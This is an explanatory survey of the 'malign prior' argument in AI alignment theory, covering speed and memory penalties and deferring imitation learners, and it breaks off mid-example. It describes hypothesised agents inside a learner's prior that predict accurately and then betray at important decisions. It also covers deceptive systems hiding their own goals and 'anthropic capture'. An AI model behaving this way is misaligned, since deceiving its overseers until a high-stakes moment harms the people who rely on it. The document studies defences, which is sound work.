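# Proposed mitigations and skeptical replies to malign-prior attacks on induction

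## The malign-prior argument and what a defence must change

Solomonoff induction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting how a string of data will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts by a weighted vote on what they print next. No real computer can carry it out. Theorists use it to model learning from data without limits on time or memory, and some AI safety researchers use it to think about learners far more capable than people.

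In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend), argued that this ideal learner could be manipulated. In his blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, he pointed out that some short programs simulate whole universes, some of which contain intelligent agents. Such agents might deliberately reproduce the learner's data to control its later predictions. The prior is "malign" if they succeed when it matters. Most of the debate since then has taken place in posts and comments on research forums, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page collects the main ones. Although there are theorems about the prior itself, the claim that it is malign rests on informal argument.

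### The prior and its arithmetic

Start with a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. It reads its program as a string of 0s and 1s and prints its output bit by bit, with no going back to correct what it has printed. The Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior, gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (To avoid double counting, a program enters the sum only if no shorter opening piece of it already does the job.) The philosopher Sven Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, offers a rough way to picture M(x): it is the chance of getting x by feeding the machine coin flips. A string gains weight by having a short program, and also by having many programs.

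Prediction is then a matter of comparing weights. Suppose the data so far are 0101, the example that Mark Xu (2020) uses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the best-known restatement of Christiano's argument. The next bit is 0 with probability

M(01010) / (M(01010) + M(01011)).

Suppose only two programs print strings beginning with 0101. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 8 bits long and prints 0101 followed by 1s forever. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the learner expects the next bit to be 0 with probability 8/9. If it is 0, the learner discards the 8-bit program.

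Since the weights are powers of two, people in this debate talk about bits instead of probabilities. The bit advantage of one hypothesis over another is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their weights. The two toy programs are 3 bits apart, or 8 to 1. Two hypotheses 10 bits apart have weights in the ratio 1,024 to 1, so if both fit the data equally well and nothing else competes, the favoured one gets about 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Evidence is measured on the same scale. A hypothesis that correctly predicts ten bits of data with certainty gains 10 bits on one that gave each of them even odds. A small number of bits can therefore mean very long odds, since 40 bits, the length of five characters of text, corresponds to about a trillion to one.

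Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the prior can be rewritten as a weighted mixture of hypotheses that each assign probabilities to data, which is why the literature uses "programs" and "hypotheses" interchangeably. It also gives the standard guarantee for such mixtures. If a predictor's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. For example, if the accurate hypothesis starts with weight 2^(−100), the learner's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most 100 bits, however long the data run. The bound does not limit how much of that excess falls on a single day.

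Sterkenburg traces the guarantee to the fact that every hypothesis in a very broad class has some positive weight, and he doubts that the preference for simplicity contributes to it. If he is right, a prior that keeps the guarantee must also give positive weight to the simulators' programs, since they belong to that class.

A learner's predictions can depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the theorem usually offered as reassurance, that for any two universal machines U and V, the weights M_U(x) and M_V(x) differ by at most a constant factor that does not depend on the string x. But that constant can be enormous, even when measured in bits. Neth describes a deliberately awkward machine on which "ten 0s, then 1s forever" has a shorter program than "0s forever". After seeing ten 0s, a learner using this machine would bet on a 1.

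### Christiano's argument in five steps

Suppose a learner gets its data from a camera, and people make important choices based on its predictions. They want it to use the intended hypothesis, which is the real process that generates the camera's data, with no one tampering. The following account of how the rival hypothesis arises comes partly from Xu and partly from a story that Christiano told in 2021 in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*.

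1. Short programs contain worlds. The prior charges for a program's length and nothing for its running time, so a few lines of code can run a universe for as long as you please. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, which hobbyists have squeezed into a handful of bytes.

2. Some of those worlds contain agents. Evolution is a fairly simple regularity, so Xu expects it to turn up in many universes. Agents with preferences tend to extend their control, and late in the life of a hospitable world they may run most of it.

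3. Some of the agents want influence elsewhere. They discover that their own physics is a very short program in some programming language, and infer that events in their world contribute to the universal prior. If anyone in another world makes decisions with that prior, these agents have a way to reach them.

4. They pick an output channel they control. Besides the laws of its world, a program needs a rule for reading bits off that world, such as "report this cell every thousand ticks". The agents cannot see the rule. They can work out which rules would be short, and write their message where those rules would look.

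5. They predict accurately, then deviate. The agents work out what data a decision-maker elsewhere would see, and write out exactly that. Every correct bit keeps their program in contention while others fail. At a decision they care about, they write what serves them.

Agents who do this are simulators, and a program that contains them is a malign hypothesis. It predicts well until a moment its simulators care about, then predicts what suits them. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes a passage from the 2016 post in which Christiano describes the targeting more precisely. In his account, the agents look for places where someone uses a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe, because they have the most leverage there. They pick one at random, weighted by importance, and output what they expect an observer there to see.

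Some of these steps are much more secure than others. A universal machine can run any computable universe, and the prior gives every program some weight, so it is hard to deny that the prior contains worlds. Everything about the agents' motives and skill is conjecture, and Christiano introduces the 2021 story as "not a particularly realistic" one. In it, a civilisation that has spread across its universe puts a tiny share of its resources into the project for a billion billion years, without ever learning whether any of it worked. Christiano thinks such odd behaviour still counts because, even if a civilisation attempts this with a probability of only 1 per cent, the program containing it loses only about 7 bits.

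The sharpest early objection concerned the output channel. Cohen argues that the inhabitants of a simulated world have no evidence about the rule that reads it. If the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possibilities, and the inhabitants cannot reason their way to the right one. Christiano answers that they can ignore every rule they cannot influence and write to many of the remaining channels at once. He adds that a rule which happens to read one particular camera on Earth is itself long and arbitrary. They therefore disagree about whether the prior gives more total weight to rules that read some ordinary camera or to rules that read something a civilisation could arrange. Christiano thinks the second total is vastly larger, but neither he nor Cohen derives a figure.

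### Why the deviation needs no extra code

An obvious reply is that a program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then switches to something else should be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. In the toy example, the program that abandons the 01 pattern is 3 bits longer than the one that keeps to it.

Xu calls this objection "malign implies complex" and answers that a program needs no extra code to be malign. The malign program contains the laws of a world and a rule for reading it, but no instruction to deceive anyone. The agents in that world arrive at the plan by thinking, just as people came to evade taxes without the laws of physics specifying it. The program would be exactly as long if the same agents had decided to predict honestly forever.

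The answer works, but only for program length. The simulation hypothesis still loses prior weight because only a fraction of such civilisations would take up the project, and only a fraction of their effort would go to this particular learner. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, adds that a learner that suspects it is in a simulation must also specify when the simulators will intervene. Only so many moments have short descriptions, so these become rarer as time goes on, and a learner that has seen many of them pass without incident should come to doubt the hypothesis. Wyeth concedes that this may take many years.

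### Bridge rules and the anthropic update

The intended hypothesis is long, which makes it seem less absurd that a program containing an alien civilisation could be a shorter account of a camera on Earth than a program containing the Earth. Xu considers a learner that must predict what a particular person will type, and lists four programs that would do it. The first simulates the person and the room, the second the Earth, the third the whole universe from its beginning, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours.

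The beginning of the universe is probably simpler to describe than the present state of the Earth, so the third program needs less code than the second to specify its starting state. But it must also locate the typist within the whole history of the universe, by specifying one planet, one keyboard and how key presses become 0s and 1s. The part of a hypothesis that specifies where in its world the learner's observations are read off is called its bridge rule, and it can take up a good deal of the program.

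A description that goes through another world can be shorter than a direct one, as Xu illustrates with a programming example. In a version of Python that required every character to be typed ten times, the shortest way to write almost any program would be to type the one command that runs ordinary Python and write the rest in that. Any safety feature of the awkward language would be lost, because the short programs would all run in ordinary Python.

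Wei Dai set out the comparison in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Wyeth calls the learner's world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria, and Dai assumes for simplicity that the two share the same physics. Write K for the length of the shortest description of something. The two totals are

intended: K(physics) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the learner)

simulated: K(physics) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the simulation).

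The physics terms cancel, leaving mostly a comparison between two pointers. Adversaria's technology and its interest in other worlds add nothing to the sum, because they develop from its starting conditions.

At first Wyeth thought this contest was a draw, since the simulators must also specify which planet they are imitating. He changed his mind because simulators care only about decision-makers. Physics alone allows a string of observations to come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the intended hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to something that thinks. The simulators consider only such sensors, so they need almost no bits for that part of the pointer. Wyeth leaves open whether this saving makes up for the bits needed to specify Adversaria's own laws when they differ from Predictoria's.

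Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, attributes the problem to the learner's point of view. In a review posted beneath Xu's essay, she calls Solomonoff induction Cartesian because its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, as if it stood outside the world. Such a learner has to explain its own position as well as the world's laws. In her fable, a godlike being summoned by wizards wonders why it woke up as itself and not as a milkmaid in a nearby village. The world's laws don't explain this, but it would make sense if someone were simulating the most important person in that world. A milkmaid would have much less reason to accept that theory.

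The anthropic update is the number of bits the simulators save by aiming only at data streams on which important decisions depend. No predictor can do well on every possible string, but the simulators don't need to. If they care about one stream in a million, they can put a million times more weight on each of those than if they spread it evenly, which saves about 20 bits. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given group of simulators, which would save 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that perhaps one decision in a thousand matters, and counting only those adds 10 more. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

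### Where each response cuts the chain

Three of the proposed responses redesign the learner. The first penalises running time, which the Solomonoff prior ignores. A speed prior gives less weight to hypotheses with long computations as well as to those with long programs, so it penalises hypotheses that simulate a universe for the very long time it takes life to evolve.

A second change keeps the malign hypotheses but drops the assumption that the learner acts on whichever hypothesis has the most weight. Instead, the learner asks a trusted person whenever its plausible hypotheses disagree. Simulators who deviate from the intended hypothesis's predictions then trigger a question, as long as the learner still considers the intended hypothesis plausible. Kosoy warned in a comment on Xu's essay that this is delicate, because a learner that stops at every tiny conflict will stop constantly, while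 one that ignores hypotheses with little weight may ignore the true one.

The third change gives up the Cartesian form. If hypotheses can describe a world without saying where the learner sits in it, they need no bridge rule, and the simulators lose the advantage of having a shorter one.

Sceptics argue for various reasons that no rebuilding is necessary. Some say the simulators' savings are too small to give their hypothesis more prior weight than the intended one. The estimates easily allow for this. Xu's own guess for a universe with agents in it ranges from 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits).

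Others doubt that the simulators could predict their target. The simulators live inside programs, and the universal prior is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it. From this, nostalgebraist concludes that what the simulators study and simulate cannot be the thing they are supposed to influence.

The remaining sceptical reply comes from John Wentworth, in another review beneath Xu's essay. He observes that, with enough data, the Solomonoff prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so simulators cannot keep deviating without losing their weight. He adds that this guarantee fails when the world reacts to the learner's predictions, as the real world does.

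If a sceptical reply holds up, the repairs are unnecessary and their drawbacks can be avoided. While the sceptical replies are still disputed, a repair can be worth making, but it reduces the learner's accuracy, restricts what the learner can represent, or takes hours of a trusted person's time.

The argument so far concerns Solomonoff induction, a learner that nobody can build. The problem may or may not carry over to real learners, and refuting the Solomonoff version might not settle whether it does. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general one can replace it.

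### Why people who doubt its practical importance still work on it

Hardly anyone in this debate expects simulators to seize control of a working system soon. Xu concedes that the problem may not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute. Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and is unsure whether the question matters for alignment at all. LessWrong lists a post by Charlie Steiner titled *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Christiano agrees that the universal prior's malignity is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. Kosoy is the main dissenter, and thinks any sufficiently powerful Cartesian learner is vulnerable.

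In the comments on Xu's essay, Christiano treats the problem as a symptom of a learner being much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, a situation its builders should want to avoid anyway. A learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power poorly, and deleting that hypothesis makes the learner even weaker. He thinks the malignity of the prior matters only when there are important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback, or gets it too late to recover, and the simulators can recognise those decisions.

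The other reason is that something similar might happen in systems people do build. Xu notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks, which is their bias toward some patterns over others before they see any data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to safely use AI systems trained to predict, lists "anthropic capture" as a major challenge. This happens when a predictor comes to treat its training data as coming from a simulation, and so predicts that whoever runs the simulation will alter the world without warning. An AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor and choosing what happens in them.

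## Penalising hypotheses for the computation they use

The Solomonoff prior penalises a hypothesis for the length of its program but not for the computing time it uses. The simulators need an enormous amount of computing time, because they must evolve, learn their own physics and simulate other worlds before their program can predict a single bit from a camera. An obvious remedy is to penalise computing time as well.

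Computer scientists had a reason to penalise hypotheses for the computation they use before anyone worried about simulators. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002 because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Several versions now exist, and their penalties differ so much that they can favour different hypotheses.

### Why simulators should be slow

If simulators run a faithful copy of our universe to predict what a camera records, the hypothesis that contains them must compute everything the intended hypothesis computes, plus the history of the simulators' own world. It must therefore be slower, so any penalty on computation time counts against it.

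The usual penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit and a thousandfold slowdown adds about 10. Xu guessed that simulators gain 30 to 40 bits by aiming only at important decisions. The penalty would cancel that advantage if their program ran between a billion and a trillion times slower than the intended one, and running one universe inside another could easily be that inefficient.

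*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that simulators might not bother to influence the prior, because they could use the computing power for other things they want. Xu replies that the computing power needed is roughly fixed and that there are many worlds to influence, so the effort could be worthwhile. A speed prior weakens this reply slightly. If a civilisation studies a thousand targets before it writes anything, the learner counts the time for all thousand, but on a logarithmic scale that adds only about 10 bits.

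The larger weakness of penalising computation time is that it might favour the simulators over the intended hypothesis. Taken literally, the intended hypothesis runs our universe from the beginning, so it has to compute every star and all the time before life evolves. The simulators need only one camera's data and can use any approximation they can invent, so a program containing them might run faster.

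### Three ways to charge for time

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define the version that is easiest to work with. They take the Solomonoff sum and divide each program's weight by its running time:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print the string x. A program's score in bits is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, and programs with lower scores get more weight.

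Schmidhuber's own prior looks similar but penalises length twice. He defines it through a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length ℓ gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so a 5-bit program gets 8 steps in phase 8 and 16 in phase 9. A program p that takes t(p, x) steps to print x therefore first does so in roughly phase ℓ + log₂ t(p, x). The prior discounts that phase by 2^(−i) and the program by a further 2^(−ℓ). Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the prior equals Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

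The case for penalising computation at this rate was partly philosophical. *The New AI* gives Schmidhuber's postulate that the total probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* motivates this by imagining a Great Programmer who computes our universe and who, like other programmers, is less likely to run a calculation the more resources it needs.

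A cruder method is to stop every program after a fixed number of steps. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a cut-off of n² steps to keep the calculation manageable. According to the paper, this cut-off does not guarantee convergence to the full speed prior, and neither does any other finite cut-off.

The harshest version penalises every step equally. Michael Cohen used such a penalty in an early draft of a design for a safe AI agent, which he posted for comment in 2019. The agent sits in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to earn reward within one session, or episode, at a time. It plans with whichever model of the world it finds most probable. The design multiplies a model's weight by a number β between 0 and 1 for each step of computation the model may use in an episode. If β is 0.9, the penalty is about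 0.15 bits per step, or about 152,000 bits for a million steps, compared with 20 bits under the logarithmic penalty.

### The theorems on speed priors

Filan and colleagues gave the first bounds on how well a speed prior predicts. They assume that the data come from a process whose probabilities a computer can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data). Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Write L for the expected total loss, over n predictions, of an ideal predictor that knows the process. The learner using their prior then has an expected loss that exceeds L by at most

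2D + 2√(L·D),

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

If the process is deterministic and correct predictions incur no loss, L is zero and the learner's errors grow at most logarithmically with the length of the data. Squaring that length only doubles this bound. However, the constants depend on the process, and the theorem doesn't give their values for a process as complicated as our world.

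For Schmidhuber's prior, Filan and colleagues prove the same kind of bound only in the deterministic case. A program that prints random data has to contain the random bits, and this prior penalises them twice. The method of proof therefore gives only a bound that can grow as fast as the data, which is useless. Filan and colleagues leave open whether the better bound holds for random data, but suspect that it doesn't.

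The priors also take a long time to compute. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior to any desired accuracy takes at most exponential time in the length of the string, and the version with single length takes at most doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential). Neither can be done in polynomial time. If a fast method existed, someone could use it to generate a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the prior assigns lower probability. That sequence would also be quick to compute, so the learner should make few errors on it, but by construction it would predict every bit wrongly.

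None of these theorems is about simulators. One shows that, as the data grow, programs lose their share of the weight if their running time grows faster than that of some program that fits the data. This does not exclude simulators, because their civilisation has to evolve only once. It might take 2^150 steps to appear but then write each further bit quickly, so the delay would matter less the longer the programs run. Once a rival program has also run for 2^150 steps, the delay adds only about one bit to the simulators' penalty. No learner will see that much data, so in practice the delay still counts. A bound on total errors does not exclude simulators either, since they may need only one error.

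### Three programs compared

An example with made-up numbers shows what the penalty does. Suppose three programs have all predicted a camera's data perfectly so far, and the one with the lowest score ranks first. The malign program is 200 bits long and has run for 2^150 steps. The true physics of our world, together with its bridge rule, takes 250 bits and 2^170 steps. The third program, a shortcut that predicts the camera's data without simulating a universe, takes 300 bits and 2^40 steps.

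| Program | Length alone | Length plus log time | Twice length plus log time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malign program | 200 | 350 | 550 |
| True physics | 250 | 420 | 670 |
| Direct shortcut | 300 | 340 | 640 |

The malign program is 50 bits shorter than the true hypothesis and 100 bits shorter than the shortcut. Adding the logarithm of time puts the shortcut 10 bits ahead of the malign program, which keeps about a thousandth of the weight. This is an improvement, but the penalty lowers the true hypothesis more than the malign program, widening the gap between them from 50 bits to 70. If length counts twice, as in Schmidhuber's version, the malign program ranks first.

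The other penalties also favour the shortcut if they are strict enough. Under a cut-off of n² steps, where n is the length of the data in bits, the shortcut qualifies once n reaches about a million, while the malign program qualifies only at 2^75. With β at 0.9, the shortcut leads by about 10^44 bits. But a per-step penalty below about 100/2^150 bits leaves the malign program ranked first.

No penalty of this kind can rank the true physics above the malign program here, because the true physics is both longer and slower. The penalty can protect the learner only by ranking some other hypothesis above the malign program. If the true physics took 2^90 steps instead, it would score 340 and beat the malign program by 10 bits. Whether the penalty favours the true physics therefore depends largely on whether the simulators can predict our observations with less computation than our own physics requires.

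Wei Dai gave a reason to fear that penalising computation time could favour malign hypotheses over the true physics. Our world is quantum mechanical, and the known general methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. The true physics would therefore receive a very heavy penalty. An alien intelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and predicts people by cruder methods might avoid most of that penalty.

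### Steep penalties reward stored answers

Cohen's draft led to long exchanges with Christiano and Dai. One of Christiano's objections was that the prior had a loophole, because the learner penalised a model for the steps it used during an episode but not for the time it took to construct the model.

Christiano supposed that an honest simulation of physics needs at least 10^15 steps per episode and that β is below 0.999, which makes the penalty more than a trillion bits. But a slightly longer program can avoid nearly all of it. The program computes in advance, without penalty, what will happen in the first N episodes for every possible sequence of actions, and stores the results in a table. During the episode, the model only has to look them up. The program needs a few extra bits, plus enough to specify N.

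Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so the table stays ahead for an extremely long time. Christiano put the crossover at the "busy beaver" number for a trillion bits, roughly the longest time a program of that length can run before it stops. No learner will run long enough to reach that point, and until then the speed penalty has no effect. Simulators can use the unpenalised construction period as easily as an honest model can, and Christiano thought they probably would take over before the crossover.

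Cohen conceded the point. He put the chance that simulators would dominate at about one in five, which he called very high for practical purposes. He then suggested penalising construction too, at perhaps a twentieth of the rate. Christiano thought this made a table much harder to build, since the table would also have to anticipate the randomness in the observations. Cohen agreed that this was good news, but disliked a defence that would fail in a world without randomness.

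Closing the loophole leaves a milder form of the problem. With a penalty of 0.15 bits per step, a program that needs a million steps to work something out would score about the same if it instead stored roughly 150,000 bits of ready-made answers. A larger penalty favours storing answers over computing them even more, and stored answers don't help predict anything new. At the extreme, as Dai pointed out, the highest-scoring model just copies random bits to its output, so it contains no simulators but also predicts nothing.

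### Mild penalties leave room for fast agents

If the penalty is small enough for the learner to use good models, an honest predictor competes with a fast agent. Cohen argued that the agent must lose. If A is the best prediction method the aliens could find, their own program, B, has to simulate the aliens, let them decide to use A, run A, and at some point mislead the learner. B is therefore slower than A, because it does everything A does and more.

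Dai answered that B may still be shorter. Writing out a good method for predicting a human being could take many bits, while a program for an intelligence with a reason to invent that method could take far fewer. His analogy was a robot stranded on a planet with no technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence that wants to get there, since a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer. When the penalty for computation time is small, the difference in length determines which hypothesis gets more weight.

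Cohen expected good methods to be short. He bet that if an efficient approximation to quantum mechanics exists, it has "a concise and lovely mathematical description". He also thought that evolved simulators would need a lot of extra computation, because they must run their methods on a computer inside a world inside the learner's program. He was 75 per cent confident that evolving life would slow the program egregiously, and 97 per cent confident that the nested computer alone would at least halve its speed. Halving the speed adds one bit to a logarithmic penalty, but far more to a penalty that counts every step equally.

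Dai then suggested that the agent to fear at moderate settings of β might be an artificial intelligence written directly into the program, rather than one that evolved in a simulated alien world. Christiano added that such a program could have almost no overhead if it had some way to write new code and hand control to it, and that a single bug in the simulated physics might provide one. Dai noted that not every universal machine allows this, and Christiano agreed that giving up the ability would be fine if it helped with safety. But he thought an agent needed very little of this ability, because most of a program's time goes into its innermost loop, so a program with that loop built in gets nearly all the savings.

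Cohen replied that each built-in routine makes the agent's program longer. If every routine is built in, the program is just an accurate predictor plus an instruction to betray, and an accurate predictor without that instruction is shorter. This argument holds in that extreme case, and his overhead argument has some force in the opposite case, where everything runs inside a simulated world. Christiano and Dai were worried about the programs in between, and nobody in the exchange did a calculation for those.

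The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out another way a malign model could save time. An honest model of the sealed room must work out the reward for every action the agent might take. A malign model could work it out only for actions that suit its own goals and report zero for the rest. Cohen replied that the malign model must compute the actions' effects on the outside world to know which ones suit its goals, and an honest model can skip that step. Which model saves more time would depend on how quickly the malign model can recognise actions that don't suit its goals.

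### A short program that reasons well

Christiano also made a more general argument, which applies even if no intelligent beings evolve. Suppose the laws of physics take a modest number of bits to write down, but a fast, accurate approximation takes far more because it uses many special tricks. A speed prior gives the approximation little weight because it is so long. But a scientist who knows the laws can derive the tricks, so a program containing the laws and a scientist is short, and it runs fast once the scientist has derived them.

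The same thing can happen in the example. Suppose a 220-bit program takes 2^90 steps to discover the 300-bit shortcut and then uses it. Its score is 310, which is lower than the shortcut's 340, so it wins. The learner has replaced a plain predictor with a program that does research, and it now matters a great deal whether that program outputs the best predictions it can find.

Cohen accepted that a speed prior would contain programs that do science, but he thought a program for "do science" would be shorter than one for "do science, then betray". This is the "malign implies complex" objection again, and Xu's answer to it also applies to a speed prior.

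Cohen proposed that the program could search for good approximations without containing an agent, by mechanically taking the first one that meets a standard of speed and accuracy. Christiano asked for a concrete search procedure that no agent would beat on both length and speed. Cohen couldn't offer one, but he expected one to exist because powerful algorithms tend to have short descriptions. Christiano saw good arguments for the honest program only in the extreme case where speed is almost all that matters, because the penalty then rules out all reasoning.

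Dai conceded that some middle setting of β might be both safe and useful, but knew of no argument that one would be, and thought searching for it by trial and error too dangerous. Cohen advised starting with a penalty so harsh that the learner outputs noise, then relaxing it. This makes the starting point safe, but one still has to know when to stop relaxing the penalty.

### Charging for memory instead

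Cohen had dropped the time penalty by the time the design was published. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) penalises memory use instead. During an episode, a model may write only on a tape with a fixed number of cells, and each cell multiplies the model's weight by β. Between episodes, the model can use a second tape of unlimited length without penalty, but it cannot output anything.

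The rule suits a setup in which the operator stays in a sealed room during the episode. Nothing outside can affect the operator until the door opens, so an honest model can wait until the episode ends to update the rest of the world. A model in which rewards depend on the outside effects of the agent's actions has to compute those effects during the episode, and should need more memory.

Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the truth. They then prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on a harmless model approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. Their evidence for the assumption is that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments use more memory. This gives some support to the idea that bigger systems take more memory to model, but it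 is far from a test on simulators. A simulated civilisation could evolve on the unpenalised tape between episodes, and the theorem excludes it only if the assumption also holds for the memory it needs during an episode.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keep this approach and say that their safety result requires a penalty on space. They also penalise a machine for its number of internal states, counting each doubling as one more cell of memory, because a model could otherwise store memory in its rules without penalty.

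### Whether the smallest circuits can contain agents

Christiano thought a steep enough penalty might still work if it were based on circuit size. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that each run once per input, so its size measures both the length of its description and the amount of computation it does. Any result that is the same for every input can be wired in beforehand. If a civilisation would spend a billion years discovering a formula, the smallest circuit would contain the formula but not the civilisation. Christiano called it an open question whether this avoids every such problem.

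Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has argued that it does not, and that even a minimal circuit can contain a misaligned search. Wiring in the answers keeps a circuit small only when there are few of them. If the task is to find a way through any maze, a circuit that searches for a route could be much smaller than one that lists every maze with its solution. A search needs some criterion for a good result. The smallest circuit will use whichever criterion takes the fewest gates to implement among those that give the right answers on the task, and this may not be the one the designers intended. Two criteria can favour the same routes through every maze in the task but different actions elsewhere. The argument shows that a misaligned minimal circuit is possible, but not how common such circuits are.

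According to a 2022 reply, a preference for both speed and simplicity disfavours deception. A deceptive system has a goal of its own, and must also conclude that it should give the answer its designers want. It can work this out every time, which takes longer, or store the conclusion, which takes up space. An honest system with the same powers of search aims at that answer directly, so it avoids this extra time or space.

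This is close to Cohen's comparison of A and B, and the problem is again the size of the penalty. If deceiving the designers makes a program 10 per cent slower, a logarithmic penalty adds about 0.14 bits, which barely changes the odds. The deceptive program may even be shorter, because what the designers want could take many more bits to state than some simple goal of its own. A penalty for every step would make the 10 per cent slowdown matter much more, but it would bring back the preference for stored answers.

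### What the penalty costs in accuracy

For data that a computer can predict in polynomial time, the bounds that Filan and colleagues prove are only a logarithmic factor worse than Solomonoff's. Their theorem gives no guarantee outside that class, and if Dai is right about quantum mechanics, the exact physics of our world may well be outside it. A learner could still do well there if a fast approximation is good enough for the purpose. Cohen accepted this limitation. He expected his agent to use the best model it could run at each stage, and to be practically intelligent once it could use about as much computation as a human brain. He said that if this turned out to be wrong, a safely chosen β would make the agent "useless, not dangerous".

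Penalising every step of computation can also keep the true hypothesis behind its rivals for a very long time. Suppose a camera supplies a million bits a second, and the true physics gains a hundredth of a bit on each over an approximation that takes less computation. Under Christiano's trillion-bit penalty, the true physics would need between four and five years to catch up. With the 2^170 steps of the example instead of 10^15, it would need far longer than the age of the universe.

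Dai noticed that the delay is always finite in Cohen's scheme, because the penalty for an episode stays the same while evidence accumulates. With any β above zero, the agent therefore eventually reaches the most accurate model, after a long series of increasingly complex ones. This made him doubt that a small β would keep the agent safe. Cohen replied that the penalty only has to outweigh any advantage a malign model gets from being shorter than an equally accurate honest one, and doesn't need to outweigh accuracy.

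That reply works only if some honest model is faster than the malign program and just as accurate, and an approximation may not be accurate enough. In the example, suppose the shortcut gives each correct bit a probability of 99 per cent, while the malign program and the true physics predict every bit with certainty. The shortcut then loses about 0.0145 bits to both of them with each bit of data. Its 10-bit lead over the malign program is gone after roughly 690 bits of data. The true physics, which started 80 bits behind the shortcut, needs about 5,500 bits of data to overtake it, and is still 70 bits behind the malign program at that point.

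## Learners that ask for help when hypotheses disagree

A penalty on computation protects a learner only if it ranks a benign hypothesis first. A deferring learner, which asks a trusted person when its plausible hypotheses disagree, only needs the intended hypothesis to stay among those it considers.

Suppose a learner handles someone's payments by predicting what that person would do. A malign hypothesis holds 99.9 per cent of the weight and the intended hypothesis holds the rest. They agree on the first million payments. On the next, the malign hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the person sending everything to a stranger, and the intended hypothesis assigns it probability 0. A learner that acts on a weighted vote sends the money with probability 99.9 per cent. If the learner instead asks the person whenever the hypotheses disagree, the person refuses. The refusal also eliminates the malign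 hypothesis, which gave it probability 0.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) turned this idea into an algorithm and proved theorems about it. Michael Cohen, whose speed-penalty draft Christiano and Dai had criticised, presented the algorithm in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a way to limit what a hypothesis with its own goals could accomplish.

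### The imitation algorithm step by step

The learner is an imitator, which tries to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would. Its hypotheses are policies, which give the probability of each action after any history of events. The intended hypothesis is the demonstrator's actual policy. At every step the imitator does four things.

1. It weighs the policies. Each policy's prior weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to every action the demonstrator has chosen so far, and the imitator then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't count, because they are no evidence about the demonstrator.

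2. It picks the policies to consult. It ranks them by weight and keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.

3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any consulted policy gives it.

4. It asks with whatever probability is left over. The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 unless the consulted policies agree exactly. When the imitator asks, the demonstrator chooses the action.

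Here is a case with two actions, A and B, and three policies.

| Policy | Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

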